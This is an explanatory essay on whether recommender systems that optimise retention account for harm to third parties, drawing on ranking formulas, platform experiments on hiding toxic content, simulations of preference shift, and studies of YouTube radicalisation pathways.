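# Can recommender systems that optimise user retention account for harm to third parties?

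## What does a retention objective count, and whom does it leave out?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user from a pool too large to browse. Recommender systems fill social media feeds, choose the next video on YouTube, and suggest products in online shops and songs on streaming services. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) traces their roots to the filtering tools of the 1990s. Most of them work by finding patterns across users, such as which items the same people tend to like. Each has an objective, the quantity that its engineers build or tune it to maximise. On many large platforms the objective is some form of retention, meaning whether users keep returning over weeks or months.

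Recommendations also affect people who never see them. A viewer may act on something in his feed and harm someone else. Whether a system tuned for retention can account for that harm depends on what its calculations include.

### How a platform builds a feed

X, formerly Twitter, publishes the code of its "For You" feed, which makes it the easiest large example to follow. According to documentation X (2026) released in May, the system first gathers candidate posts when a user opens the app. Some are recent posts from accounts the user follows. To find posts from other accounts, a model turns the user's history and every available post into lists of numbers and retrieves the posts whose numbers are closest to the user's. The system then removes duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked accounts.

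Next comes ranking. A larger model takes the user's history and predicts, for each remaining post, how likely this user is to like it, reply to it, repost it, mute its author, report it and so on. The May version lists 15 such actions. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walk-through of the code X released in August, puts the number of predictions at about sixty. The score of a post is a weighted sum:

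score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here pₖ is the predicted probability that this viewer takes action k, and wₖ is the weight the company gives that action. After the sum, a re-ranking step lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author and posts from strangers, and a final filter removes spam and gore. Thirty-five of the few thousand candidate posts reach the screen.

Other platforms use the same approach. Cunningham (2023) believes that almost all personalised recommenders rank mainly on a weighted average of predicted engagement, and names YouTube, Netflix and Amazon as examples. Cunningham wrote *Ranking by Engagement* for the Integrity Institute, an association of people who work on platform safety.

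A post's rank depends heavily on the weight given to each predicted reaction. According to Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, the August release gave a like a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, a copied link 20, a tap on "not interested" −43.2 and a report −234. In an invented example, one post has a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.005% chance of a report, so it scores 0.05 + 0.05 − 0.012, or about 0.09. A more provocative post has a 4% chance of a like, 3% of a reply and 0.02% of a report. It scores 0.02 + 0.15 − 0.047, or about 0.12, and ranks higher, although the viewer is four times as likely to report it. By early December, according to Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, the weight of a like had changed to 0.708 and that of "not interested" to −55.72. Platforms often adjust their ranking weights, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter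 Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* noted at the time of an earlier release.

Every p in the sum concerns the viewer. Some readers of the August code divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. The next day, X's developers added a comment explaining that the weight multiplies the chance that the viewer will report the post, which is on average more than a thousand times smaller than the chance of a like. Antipov adds that a negative reaction affects ranking only if the post reached the person in their own home feed, so people who open a post from a link in a group chat and report it en masse should not have the same effect. This is a sensible defence against organised pile-ons. It also means that someone who is targeted by a post and hears of it from a friend cannot influence its ranking as a viewer can, though their complaint may still reach X's moderators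 by another route.

### From clicks to return visits

Engagement means a user's immediate actions on an item, such as clicking, watching, liking or sharing. Retention means that users keep coming back, and companies often measure it by daily active users, the number of people who open the app on a given day. Feeds rank items by engagement, but the companies' goal is retention. Cunningham writes that their leaders would give up a good deal of engagement for more daily active users, and that most listed platforms report only one non-financial number each quarter, the count of active users. Companies still give individual teams targets for short-term engagement, mainly because it is easier to measure.

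TikTok's version became public in 2021, when a New York Times columnist obtained an internal document explaining the app's algorithm to non-technical staff (Smith, in *How TikTok reads your mind*). TikTok confirmed that the document was genuine, according to *What Makes TikTok Tick*. The "ultimate goal", as Gizmodo quoted from the Times, was to add daily active users, through retention and time spent. *The suprisingly familiar character of the TikTok algorithm* (Carrigan, 2021) reproduces a simplified formula with the same structure as X's. It multiplies predicted likes, comments, playtime and plays each by a value and adds the results.

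Before retention, companies optimised for two cruder measures, clicks and time spent. Early systems often maximised clicks, which rewarded items with catchy titles and little substance. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) describes how Yahoo and Facebook responded by adding dwell time, the time a user spends on a page before returning to the list. YouTube switched from clicks to watch time in 2012. Clicks fell at first, but retention rose in the long run. Watch time is also flawed, because a person can lose an evening to an app and delete it the next morning. The company makes money when people keep coming back, through subscriptions or years of advertising.

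Engagement remains a decent proxy, meaning a measurable stand-in for something hard to measure. Cunningham reports that experiments comparing engagement-ranked feeds with chronological ones typically find 1% to 9% more daily active users in the ranked group, and at least 10% more time spent.

### How platforms pursue retention

Nobody can observe how much a single post contributed to a user's return three weeks later. Platforms therefore optimise retention indirectly, most commonly through A/B tests, which give randomly chosen users different versions of a system and compare the results. For example, one group gets a feed with a reply weight of 5, another gets a feed with a weight of 6, and the company keeps the version that brings more people back. Netflix's engineers have described comparing viewing hours and cancellation rates across versions of their algorithm.

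There is some simple mathematics behind the choice of weights. Suppose a platform has two scores for each item, predicted engagement e and a measure of quality q, scaled to have the same spread. Cunningham gives the best estimate of the item's contribution to retention, r, when all three are jointly normal:

E[r | e, q] = [(ρₑ − γρ_q)·e + (ρ_q − γρₑ)·q] / (1 − γ²)

The symbols ρₑ and ρ_q stand for the correlations of engagement and quality with retention, and γ for the correlation between engagement and quality. With illustrative values of 0.3, 0.1 and −0.3 respectively, engagement gets a weight of about 0.36 and quality about 0.21. Quality has only a third of engagement's correlation with retention but more than half its weight, because it corrects for the clickbait that engagement overrates. If a measure of harm to outsiders replaced quality, its weight would depend entirely on how well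 it helped to predict return visits, regardless of how bad the harm was.

Platforms can also survey users. Facebook has asked users whether a post was worth their time, and YouTube asks people to rate videos it recommended earlier. Few users answer, so engineers train a model to predict each user's answer for each item and add the prediction to the item's score. Stray and colleagues call this practice common in industry. Some platforms instead look for behaviour that predicts that a user will return. At Pinterest, the method in *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) places the items a user will probably save and revisit at the top.

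Reinforcement learning is the most direct way to optimise retention. Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues (2025) note in *RecoMind* that most large systems learn from immediate feedback. A reinforcement learner instead chooses a sequence of recommendations to maximise reward over time, and the reward can be anything the platform can log. *RecoMind* used satisfaction within one session as the reward, and it beat the usual approach in an A/B test on a video platform. For retention, the reward would be the user's next visit. The learner then has to work out which of the hundreds of items shown beforehand contributed to that visit, and users can take three to six months to adapt fully to a change in recommendations, so the signal is weak and delayed.

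What all these methods have in common is that the evidence comes from users. They click, answer a survey, or come back.

### Who bears the cost, and what the platform can record

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who took no part in the transaction that caused it. Navigation apps can create externalities. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) treats these apps as recommender systems, alongside social media. When an app sends drivers down a residential street to avoid a jam, the drivers save a few minutes and keep using the app. The residents get noise, fumes and a road their children can no longer cross alone. Some residents may use the app too, but the records of their own journeys don't cover the traffic outside their homes. Stray and colleagues use the same case to connect recommender systems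 with the economics of externalities.

A third party here is anyone harmed by a recommendation shown to someone else, whether or not they have an account on the platform. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* (Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2025) limits the term to people who have no direct interaction with the system. The wider meaning is more useful here because a victim may well have an account, and having one helps them very little.

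| Who | What a recommendation can bring them | What the platform can record |
|---|---|---|
| The viewer | Entertainment, information, wasted evenings, false beliefs | Clicks, watch time, survey answers, return visits |
| Other users | Conversation or abuse from the viewer | Their own activity and the reports they file |
| Creators | An audience, or none | Views, followers, how often they post |
| Advertisers | Sales, or an advert next to something vile | Spending, clicks on adverts, complaints |
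| People outside | Traffic, harassment, violence | As a rule, nothing |

Researchers face the same imbalance. Burke and colleagues write that typical recommendation datasets contain little or no information about anyone except the people who received the recommendations. The four goals in TikTok's internal document are "user value", "long-term user value", "creator value" and "platform value", and none of them belongs to the last row of the table.

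In an extreme case of harm to third parties, an 18-year-old white supremacist shot dead ten Black people and wounded three others at a Tops supermarket in Buffalo, New York, on 14 May 2022. He had written that he came to his beliefs online. Survivors and relatives of the dead later sued several of the companies whose platforms he had used.

A shooting of that kind can harm people who have no account anywhere and so never appear in retention data. If a victim does have an account, it becomes inactive, and the log looks the same as that of a user who got bored and moved to another app. Nothing in the log links the inactivity to what a different user watched months earlier. The attacker's own record may show high retention, because someone who comes back every day for more extremist material adds to daily active users until he is arrested.

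### When a platform does count the other person

Some systems do look beyond the person holding the phone. On a dating app every recommendation involves two users, and an algorithm that simply maximises matches piles attention on a popular few while the rest give up and leave. Kishimoto, Takehi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness*, propose to maximise retention on both sides instead. Their method estimates for each user x a curve f(x, m), the probability that x stays on the platform after m matches. It then looks for the recommendations that make this total as large as possible:

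(rise in f for the user who sees the list) + (sum of the rises in f for the users on the list)

In the paper's toy example, one candidate would gain the most from being shown to the user, but the user would gain the most from seeing a different one. Showing either candidate raises the two people's chances of staying by a combined 50 percentage points. The method picks a third candidate, for whom the combined gain is 60 points. On synthetic data and on data from a Japanese dating platform, the method kept more users than methods that maximise matches or spread exposure more evenly.

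An objective can therefore include effects on people other than the viewer without unusual engineering. Social feeds already do a looser version of this. Cunningham writes that companies will accept slightly lower retention in an experiment in return for more engagement, because a like or a comment makes the platform more attractive to the person who receives it. The dating formula from Kishimoto and colleagues counts two customers instead of one, but its second term measures only the change in the other person's probability of staying. A user who would stay whatever happened adds nothing to that term, however much a match delights or hurts them. A person with no account has no curve f, so the formula leaves them out.

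### The gap in symbols

Let w stand for all the choices a platform makes in its ranking, the weights above all. Let R(w) be retention: the sum, over all users, of the probability that each one returns. Let H(w) be the harm that recommendations cause to third parties, in the same units as R, which already requires somebody to decide how many return visits an injury outweighs. The platform chooses w to maximise

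R(w)

while society has reason to care about

R(w) − H(w).

Even the second expression gives the platform too much credit, because it counts a return visit as a benefit to the user, and people return to things they regret.

The value of w that maximises retention, R, is generally not the one that minimises harm, H. If both vary smoothly, a small change in the weights near the maximum of R barely affects retention but will generally affect harm. Some small change in the ranking would therefore reduce harm while losing almost no users, but a platform that measures only R cannot tell which change that is.

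It is easy to subtract a term for third-party harm, H, from the retention objective, R, but hard to estimate H. R comes from logs the platform already keeps, while H depends on what happens outside the platform to people who give it no data. Omitting H would matter much less if the material that leads to harm also put viewers off, because R would then fall as H rose, and the platform would cut back on that material to protect retention.

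## Does harmful content drive users away, so that retention corrects the problem?

Some kinds of bad content do drive users away. People who keep clicking on headlines that promise a scandal and finding nothing behind them eventually open the app less often. A platform that optimises only for clicks will keep showing such headlines, while one that optimises for return visits has a self-interested reason to stop.

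### Disappointment costs visits

Engagement measures a person's immediate reaction, so ranking by it favours whatever looks good at first glance. Cunningham compares this to selling apples by their looks alone, which would leave shoppers with beautiful, bland apples. The problem is small for jokes and holiday photos, whose whole value is visible at once, but serious for factual claims, because a reader scrolling through a feed can't see whether they are true.

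Cunningham adds a small model of how this works among publishers. Honest publishers run the most intriguing of their true headlines, and dishonest ones run the most intriguing headlines they can invent. Readers can't tell the two apart, but they learn that more intriguing headlines are less likely to be true. In equilibrium, every headline above some threshold of interest κ is worth the same to a reader on average, so a headline with interest s is true with probability κ/s. A headline twice as intriguing as the threshold is false half the time. Readers allow for this but still click, and they keep getting disappointed. If the platform removes the false headlines, each click is worth more, and readers have more reason to come back.

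People who work on ranking report much the same. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a day-long workshop with 18 participants, including staff from seven large platforms. The participants generally believed that many measures of quality increase long-term retention when a platform adds them to its ranking. A measure of quality here is a score that is the same for every user, such as the probability that an item is spam.

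The public evidence includes two tests of whether low-quality content drives users away. Facebook removed some of the quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than the rest and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. YouTube lowered the scores of videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and exceeded that of a comparison group. Either company would have concluded that low-quality content was good for business if it had stopped its test after three weeks.

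These results link quality to retention, but the evidence is about content that disappoints users rather than abuse. Cunningham and colleagues include toxicity and nudity scores among their quality measures, but the terms that mattered most in the Facebook test were those against clickbait and "ad farms", websites that exist to show adverts.

### Asking people whether they will return

Researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, have tried to measure this kind of disappointment directly. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked users of a video feed, immediately after a recommendation, how likely they were to return to the app "to view more posts like this". They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries, on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". They asked other users one of two more familiar questions, whether the video was worth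 their time or whether it matched their interests.

The researchers then tried to predict whether each person would return to watch videos the next day. A model that used the person's past and same-day activity, their reactions to the video, details of the video and some demographics was right 78% of the time. Adding the answer to the return question raised its accuracy to 83%. Neither of the familiar questions made a significant difference. The return question also helped with people who had little history on the platform, raising accuracy from 73% to 76%. Among those people, an answer of "very likely" raised the predicted chance of return by 8.3 percentage points, more than any like, share or comment did.

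Bakhshi and colleagues then trained another model to estimate p, the probability that a given user would answer "likely" or "very likely" about a given video. They used it to adjust the ranking:

new score = old score + α, if p is above 0.76

new score = old score − β(0.38 − p), if p is below 0.38

Videos in between kept their old score. The constants α and β set the size of the boost and the demotion. In a 14-day A/B test, sessions per user rose by 0.030% (95% confidence interval 0.004% to 0.056%). Reported content fell by 1.36%, and taps on "not interested" fell by 2.6%.

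The gain in sessions is tiny, and two weeks is short when users can take months to adapt to a new ranking. In the conference version of the paper, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) describe the outcome as "short-horizon" retention. Still, this is the best support available for relying on retention to reduce harm. The platform tried to please users enough to bring them back, and complaints also fell, without anyone having to define harm.

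However, the survey asks only viewers, and someone who enjoys videos vilifying a minority may well say that he is "very likely" to return for more. A model trained on such answers will learn to predict them, and the videos will get the boost α in his feed. The fall in reports doesn't rule this out, because reports would also fall if the system showed the same videos less to people who object to them and more to people who don't.

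### Low-quality content and sensitive content

Cunningham divides what people often call "bad content" into two kinds. Low-quality content, such as clickbait, spam and misleading headlines, disappoints viewers. Sensitive content, such as nudity, abuse, hate speech and hyper-partisan politics, may offend or harm. A hateful post can be well made and deliver what it promises.

He summarises his view of the industry's experience in a table of correlations. Retention rises with engagement, quality, and what users say in surveys that they want. Engagement falls with quality but rises with sensitivity. Users also tend to say that they want sensitive material. Quality is unrelated to either sensitivity or stated preferences. The correlation between retention and sensitivity in his table is zero.

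That zero is a little odd, because Cunningham also writes that demoting sensitive content often hurts retention, and he infers from this that the correlation is positive. His formula for combining two signals shows what depends on it. Put sensitivity s in the place of quality, and suppose that engagement e has a correlation of 0.3 with retention and 0.3 with sensitivity. If sensitivity has no correlation with retention, the best estimate of a post's contribution to retention is

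0.33e − 0.10s

and a platform that wants nothing except return visits will demote sensitive posts slightly, because engagement overrates them. If the correlation between sensitivity and retention is 0.15, the estimate becomes

0.28e + 0.07s

and the same platform will promote them. The break-even point is a correlation of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. These numbers are invented, but the correlations that Cunningham describes are weak enough for the answer to go either way.

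A zero correlation is also consistent with his observation that demoting sensitive content reduces retention. Platforms already penalise this content, partly under pressure from advertisers and regulators. If the existing penalty is larger than the one that would maximise retention, platforms will lose users by increasing it, even though sensitive posts don't attract users on balance.

On either reading, retention doesn't account for the harm a post does to third parties. Cunningham also puts the typical effect of sensitive content on retention at around 0.1% or less, so even where such content drives users away, the platform has little incentive to show less of it.

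According to Cunningham, platforms that surveyed users about sensitive content have often been disappointed to find them fairly positive about it, and people often rate misinformation as "informative". But Cunningham and colleagues also quote Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, who wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what the rules allow, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". So there is some evidence that viewers regret some sensitive content, and a platform that tracks retention may learn to show them less of what they regret.

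### What happened when researchers hid toxic posts

Much of Cunningham's account rests on experiments that companies have not published. The closest public test comes from Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*. In July 2022 they recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter adverts, who installed a browser extension that recorded their use of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. After the first two weeks, the extension hid toxic posts, comments and replies from 391 randomly chosen participants for six weeks, and hid nothing from the other 351.

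The extension used a program that estimates the share of human raters who would call a text toxic, and hid any text with an estimate above 0.3. The raters' instructions described a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and somewhat likely to make people leave a discussion. If that description is right, hiding such comments should make people more likely to stay.

Hiding toxic content reduced people's use of the platforms. The extension hid about 7% of the content and cut the average toxicity of what people saw by 73%. Their time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9%, and their time on YouTube by 0.6 minutes, or 7%. Time on Twitter didn't change significantly, but people opened it 1.4 fewer times a day. Facebook offered them 27% fewer adverts. Engagement fell most among people who had seen the most toxic material beforehand.

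A separate survey experiment with 4,120 people suggests why. Participants who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to click through to the comments, although clicking earned them nothing. There was also some evidence that people wanted more money to read hateful posts again than to read similar neutral ones. They were curious about posts they would rather not have seen, which makes engagement a bad guide to what is good for them.

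Cunningham had doubts about an earlier version of the study. Hiding 7% of content on Facebook had apparently reduced consumption there by 20%, which seemed far too much to him. The effects looked weak when plotted over time, and he found it hard to follow the argument that people dropping out of the study had not distorted the results.

The 2025 version handles dropouts fairly well. About 91% of the treated group and 87.5% of the control group stayed to the end, and neither toxicity nor time spent beforehand predicted who left. The effect on an overall index of engagement was also stable from week to week. However, the fall in consumption is still out of proportion to the amount of content hidden. On Facebook the extension hid 4.9% of content, and consumption fell by 23%, even counting the hidden posts as consumed. Daily use varied widely among a fairly small number of participants, so the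 true effect could well be smaller.

A longer study, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), found mixed effects. It tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 people in the United States over six months around the 2024 election. The rankings promoted constructive or informative posts, and one also demoted toxic posts. On average, the changes reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 minutes on X. The ranking that demoted toxic posts showed the same pattern. X's more hostile feed seems to have reduced the time people spent there, so X could have improved the feed without losing any of that time.

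Neither experiment settles how retention itself changes, because minutes per day are only a proxy for it. In YouTube's test of trashy videos, the effect took about three months to change sign, twice as long as the toxicity experiment lasted. Some of the people who drifted away from Facebook when it showed less toxic content might have come back. But the results from X and Facebook differ in direction, so a platform that follows its usage figures will reduce hostile content in one place and keep it in another, for reasons unrelated to the people it harms.

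### The viewer is often not the target

Hostile posts may hold people's attention because the hostility is aimed at somebody else. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) report a similar experiment on Facebook, X and Reddit. They tested how hiding toxic posts affected symptoms of anxiety and depression, which they measured among 664 people after six weeks. They had seen reasons beforehand for an effect in either direction. Hiding toxic posts worsened the symptoms by 0.15 standard deviations and made people feel lonelier. Hiding a similar number of posts at random had no such effect.

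Most of the toxic political posts that the extension hid and that had a recognisable allegiance came from the viewer's own side, which helps explain the result. A supporter of one party who sees friends insulting the other party has the company of people who agree, and loses some of it when those posts are hidden. The effect on mental health is surprising, and more than half of the people who enrolled are missing from the final analysis, so the finding needs to be replicated. If it holds up, waiting for disgusted viewers to leave is a poor way to deal with this sort of content.

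In the first toxicity experiment, when people saw less toxic material, their own posts also became less toxic, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. This benefits the people who would have read those posts or been their targets. Retention figures would not capture that benefit, because they would show only that the users with less toxic feeds spent less time on the platform.

### A simulated society with a recommender in it

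Carvalho (2022), in *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem*, uses a theoretical model to study what would happen to a small artificial society if its recommender were rewarded for retention. Each user is a node in a network, is either a cooperator or a defector, and plays the Prisoner's Dilemma with everyone they are connected to. Two cooperators get 1 point each and two defectors get nothing. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 2 points and the cooperator loses 1.

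At each step the simulation picks a user, x, and one of x's contacts, y. Then one of two things can happen. The user x may copy y's strategy, with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(f_y − f_x)))

where f is the total that each earns from all their contacts and β sets how sensitive people are to the difference. The more successful y is, the likelier x is to copy. Alternatively, if y is a defector, x may try to drop the connection and ask the recommender for somebody new. Whether the attempt succeeds also depends on the two players' earnings.

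Carvalho gives the recommender one of two reward functions. The "engagement maximiser" gets its reward from the number of requests for new contacts, and the "aligned recommender" from the number of cooperators at the end. Users ask for new contacts only when they have a defector to get rid of, so the engagement maximiser gets more reward when there are many defectors, even though society does best when there are none.

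On networks of 10 to 500 users, recommenders that learned to maximise requests through reinforcement learning generally left few cooperators. The exception was the network of 30 users, where about half still cooperated at the end. On networks of 1,000 users, the final share of cooperators, averaged over 30 runs, was about 0.06 with the engagement maximiser and 0.52 with the aligned recommender.

That comparison supports only limited conclusions, because Carvalho used simple rules in place of trained recommenders. Training on 1,000 users took more computing power and time than he had. The figure of 0.06 comes from the rule standing in for the engagement maximiser, which introduces people to a random user. The figure of 0.52 comes from the rule standing in for the aligned recommender, which introduces them to a random cooperator. When users had no recommender and met their contacts' contacts,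 cooperation died out completely, so the engagement maximiser's stand-in did slightly better than no recommender.

A bigger problem is that the simulation doesn't measure retention. Its users never leave, so it counts their requests for new contacts instead, which is a strange substitute. A request is a sign that a user is unhappy with somebody, so it is more like skipping to the next video than coming back next month. When everyone in the network cooperates, the requests stop because everyone is content, but contented users of a real platform would probably return. The simulation does show that a recommender can benefit from a problem it is supposed to solve, which is a good argument against rewarding engagement but a much weaker one against rewarding retention.

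### Competition, and people who can't leave

Carvalho points out that in the real world people will abandon a recommender if it is bad enough. He therefore ran further simulations in which several recommenders compete. Each user has one recommender and may switch to a neighbour's if the neighbour is earning more. When 90% of users started with the engagement maximiser and 10% with the aligned recommender, the aligned one ended up with about 56% of users, and 47% of the population cooperated. When 10% started with the engagement maximiser and the rest relied on their own contacts, the engagement maximiser's share fell to 7.5%. Carvalho concludes that competition between recommenders generally makes the society better off.

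These runs use the same simple rules, and a trained recommender might use more complex strategies. Carvalho suspects that one could learn to treat people well until most of them had joined and then exploit them. The basic mechanism is still plausible. If a recommender surrounds people with cheats, those people become poorer, notice that others are doing better, and leave.

The correction works in Carvalho's game because everyone a defector harms is also a user. A victim's loss lowers their score, and the score drives people to switch. Carvalho mentions offline effects when describing what such models should represent, but his game does not include anyone offline.

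Suppose a recommender is good at bringing hostile people together. They get on well, so a typical member earns 20 points more than a neighbour who uses a rival. In the competition runs, β is 0.05 for the choice of recommender, so when the neighbour compares earnings with that member, the chance of switching is 1/(1 + e^(−0.05 × 20)), or about 73%. If the members also attack people outside the network, the difference in earnings is still 20 points and the chance of switching is still 73%, however many people they hurt, so competition in this example spreads the harmful recommender.

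Carvalho's measure of social good also leaves out harm to outsiders. If the members all cooperate with each other, the network scores a perfect 1.0, whatever they do to everyone else. The "aligned recommender" would then be aligned only with the members' interests.

Some evidence of this problem comes from outside simulations. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues used an extension to hide toxic posts from people, those people spent 1.8 more minutes a day on sites where it hid nothing. This was a 22% increase, mainly from other social media such as Reddit. A company that hides toxic posts when its rivals do not may therefore lose some of its users' attention to them. If those users later harass or attack someone, the harm to that person is the same whichever app the users were looking at.

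Competition between platforms helps victims more when they have accounts. People who are abused on one platform can move to another that protects them better, and some of their friends may follow. Their departure lowers the first platform's retention, which gives it a reason to act if it can work out why they left. This is only a partial remedy, because many targets will put up with a lot of abuse before leaving the platform where their friends or customers are.

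Retention works best as a corrective when users regret what they were recommended, blame the platform, and use it less before the company's test ends. Clickbait, scams and videos with little substance often have this effect. Retention works less well when a video teaches viewers to hate their neighbours and they are glad of it, because they don't regret the recommendation, blame the platform or use it less.

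## Do recommendations make viewers more extreme?

A recommender can raise retention by finding videos that suit its viewers or, in principle, by changing their preferences. If people with extreme views come back more often than moderates, a system that optimises retention over a long enough period can raise it by making moderates extreme, even if nobody at the company intends this.

In an invented example, a moderate viewer opens an app 10 times a month and an extremist opens it 15 times. For one month, the app can show a moderate viewer material that mostly bores him but has a 10% chance of drawing him into an extremist scene. He opens the app only 8 times that month, so a system that maximises visits over a single month will avoid showing the material. In each later month, though, the expected gain is half a visit (10% of 5), so over a year the app gains an expected 11 × 0.5 − 2 = 3.5 visits.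 A retention objective would give those visits the same weight as visits gained by showing better videos.

### An incentive that short-sighted training can hide

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020), Krueger, Maharaj and Leike study learning systems that change the population supplying their data. They describe two ways a news service could do this. If it promotes inflammatory articles, it may attract readers with extreme views and put off moderates, which changes the audience without changing any individual. The articles may also change individual readers, since people who have seen a fake story tend to find it more believable afterwards and will presumably be more interested in others like it. Either change can make clicks easier to predict, and engineers reward the system for predicting them accurately.

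Whether a system acts on this incentive depends on how engineers train it. A model that learns only from the next click gets no credit for changes that pay off later. Krueger and colleagues tested how reliable that protection is with a game in which a player meets its own previous move:

reward = (1 if it cooperated last round) − (½ if it cooperates now) − ½

Cooperating loses a learner half a point now but gains it a whole point in the next round. A learner that considers only the current round should therefore never cooperate, and ordinary learning algorithms did not. The researchers then trained many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Large populations often learned to cooperate because this selection rewarded the long-term strategy, even though each learner's own training still rewarded only the current round.

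Platforms also use A/B tests to choose between versions of their systems. If one version of a short-sighted ranking model brings more people back by changing their interests, the platform is more likely to keep it. A company compares only a few versions over weeks or months, so it is unlikely to find an elaborate strategy by chance. Still, using short-sighted models doesn't entirely remove the incentive to change viewers' interests.

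### Simulated viewers

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated a recommender that plans ahead. They represented each user's preferences and each item as directions on a circle. A user gets more value from an item the closer the two directions are. All the users' preferences started near 130°. They made users with preferences around 80° and 270° choose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement from anyone whose preferences moved there.

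They compared a short-sighted recommender with one that used reinforcement learning to maximise total engagement over time. They scored the items users chose against three sets of preferences: the users' preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed if they had seen random recommendations.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Starting preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
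|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, but its recommendations were worthless when judged by the users' original tastes. The short-sighted recommender also shifted users' tastes, though less. The penalty largely prevented the shift but reduced the long-horizon recommender's engagement by about 30%.

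Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to manipulate, and they say that not every real setting will be like this. Krueger and colleagues also acknowledge that in their simulated news service, every recommendation increases a user's interest in its topic "by construction". In that simulation, selecting among learners produced more accurate predictions and made both the audience and its interests change faster. The effect appeared only in learners that were already more than 60% accurate.

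The simulations show that a recommender can learn to exploit a weakness in its users if the weakness exists, but not that real people have it or that exploiting it would push them towards extremism. The same mechanism could instead give moderates a strong interest in baking videos. Most large deployed systems also learn from immediate feedback, so they are closer to the table's first row than its second.

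### Early signs of a pipeline

The best-known warning that recommendations make viewers more extreme comes from a 2018 newspaper essay by the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci. As Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) recount in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, she wrote that YouTube offered stronger and stronger versions of whatever people watched, so that videos of Donald Trump's rallies led to white supremacist rants and videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons.

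In an internal Facebook presentation from 2016, the researcher Monica Lee reported that extremist content was thriving in more than a third of large German political groups. She also reported that 64% of all joins to extremist groups came from Facebook's recommendation tools, mainly "Groups You Should Join" and "Discover". After the presentation leaked, Facebook said it had fixed the problems with its recommendations.

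The 64% figure is based on users' behaviour, and it shows that most joins to extremist groups came through recommendations. It doesn't show how many of those people would have found a similar group by searching or through a friend. The figure would also be more informative alongside the share for all groups. If recommendations also led to 64% of joins to gardening groups, the tools were not favouring extremism, although they were still helping extremist groups to recruit. Some of the people who joined may also have been extremists already.

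Outside researchers could only use data that YouTube made public. In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019) collected more than 72 million comments on 330,925 videos from 349 channels. They sorted the channels into ordinary media and three other groups. The "Intellectual Dark Web" discusses subjects such as race and IQ without necessarily endorsing extreme views, the "Alt-lite" entertains white supremacist ideas but disowns them, and the "Alt-right" openly supports ideas such as a white ethnostate. They used growing consumption of Alt-right videos as a proxy for radicalisation.

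They found that people who had at first commented only on the two milder groups consistently went on to comment on Alt-right channels, and made up a significant share of the commenters there. This movement was much stronger than the movement from the media channels to the Alt-right channels. About half of the people who commented on Alt-right channels in 2018 also commented on the milder ones. Alt-right videos drew close to one comment for every five views that year, which fits the assumption that extreme audiences are unusually engaged.

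The comments can't show why people moved. To examine the algorithm, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues collected more than two million recommendations between May and July 2019. Alt-lite channels were easy to reach from the Intellectual Dark Web. Alt-right videos were reachable only through YouTube's channel recommendations, not its video recommendations.

Mark Ledwich and Anna Zaitsev replied the same year with an analysis that suggested the opposite. According to *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026), they found that YouTube's algorithm tended to favour mainstream media over radical or fringe channels. Ledwich also objected that the comment study had not counted people moving away from the Alt-right. This is a good objection, because if as many people left as joined, the same comments would be evidence of turnover rather than of a pipeline.

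*YouTube, The Great Radicalizer* (2022) argues that audits using accounts with no viewing history probably underestimate the problem. It cites two such audits, in which 5% and 16% of the recommendation paths led from moderate to extreme channels. Both left out personalisation, so neither recorded what YouTube would recommend to someone who already watched extreme videos every night. The paper's own audit used accounts that had first been trained on political videos. According to Liu and colleagues, it covered 100,000 automated accounts and found that YouTube did direct right-wing accounts to extreme videos, but that extremity rose only slightly along a chain of recommendations.

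### Who watches extremist channels

YouTube changed its recommender in 2019 and reported that people spent much less time watching "borderline" videos it had recommended. Nobody outside the company can recreate the earlier system, so the better-designed studies that followed all describe the later one.

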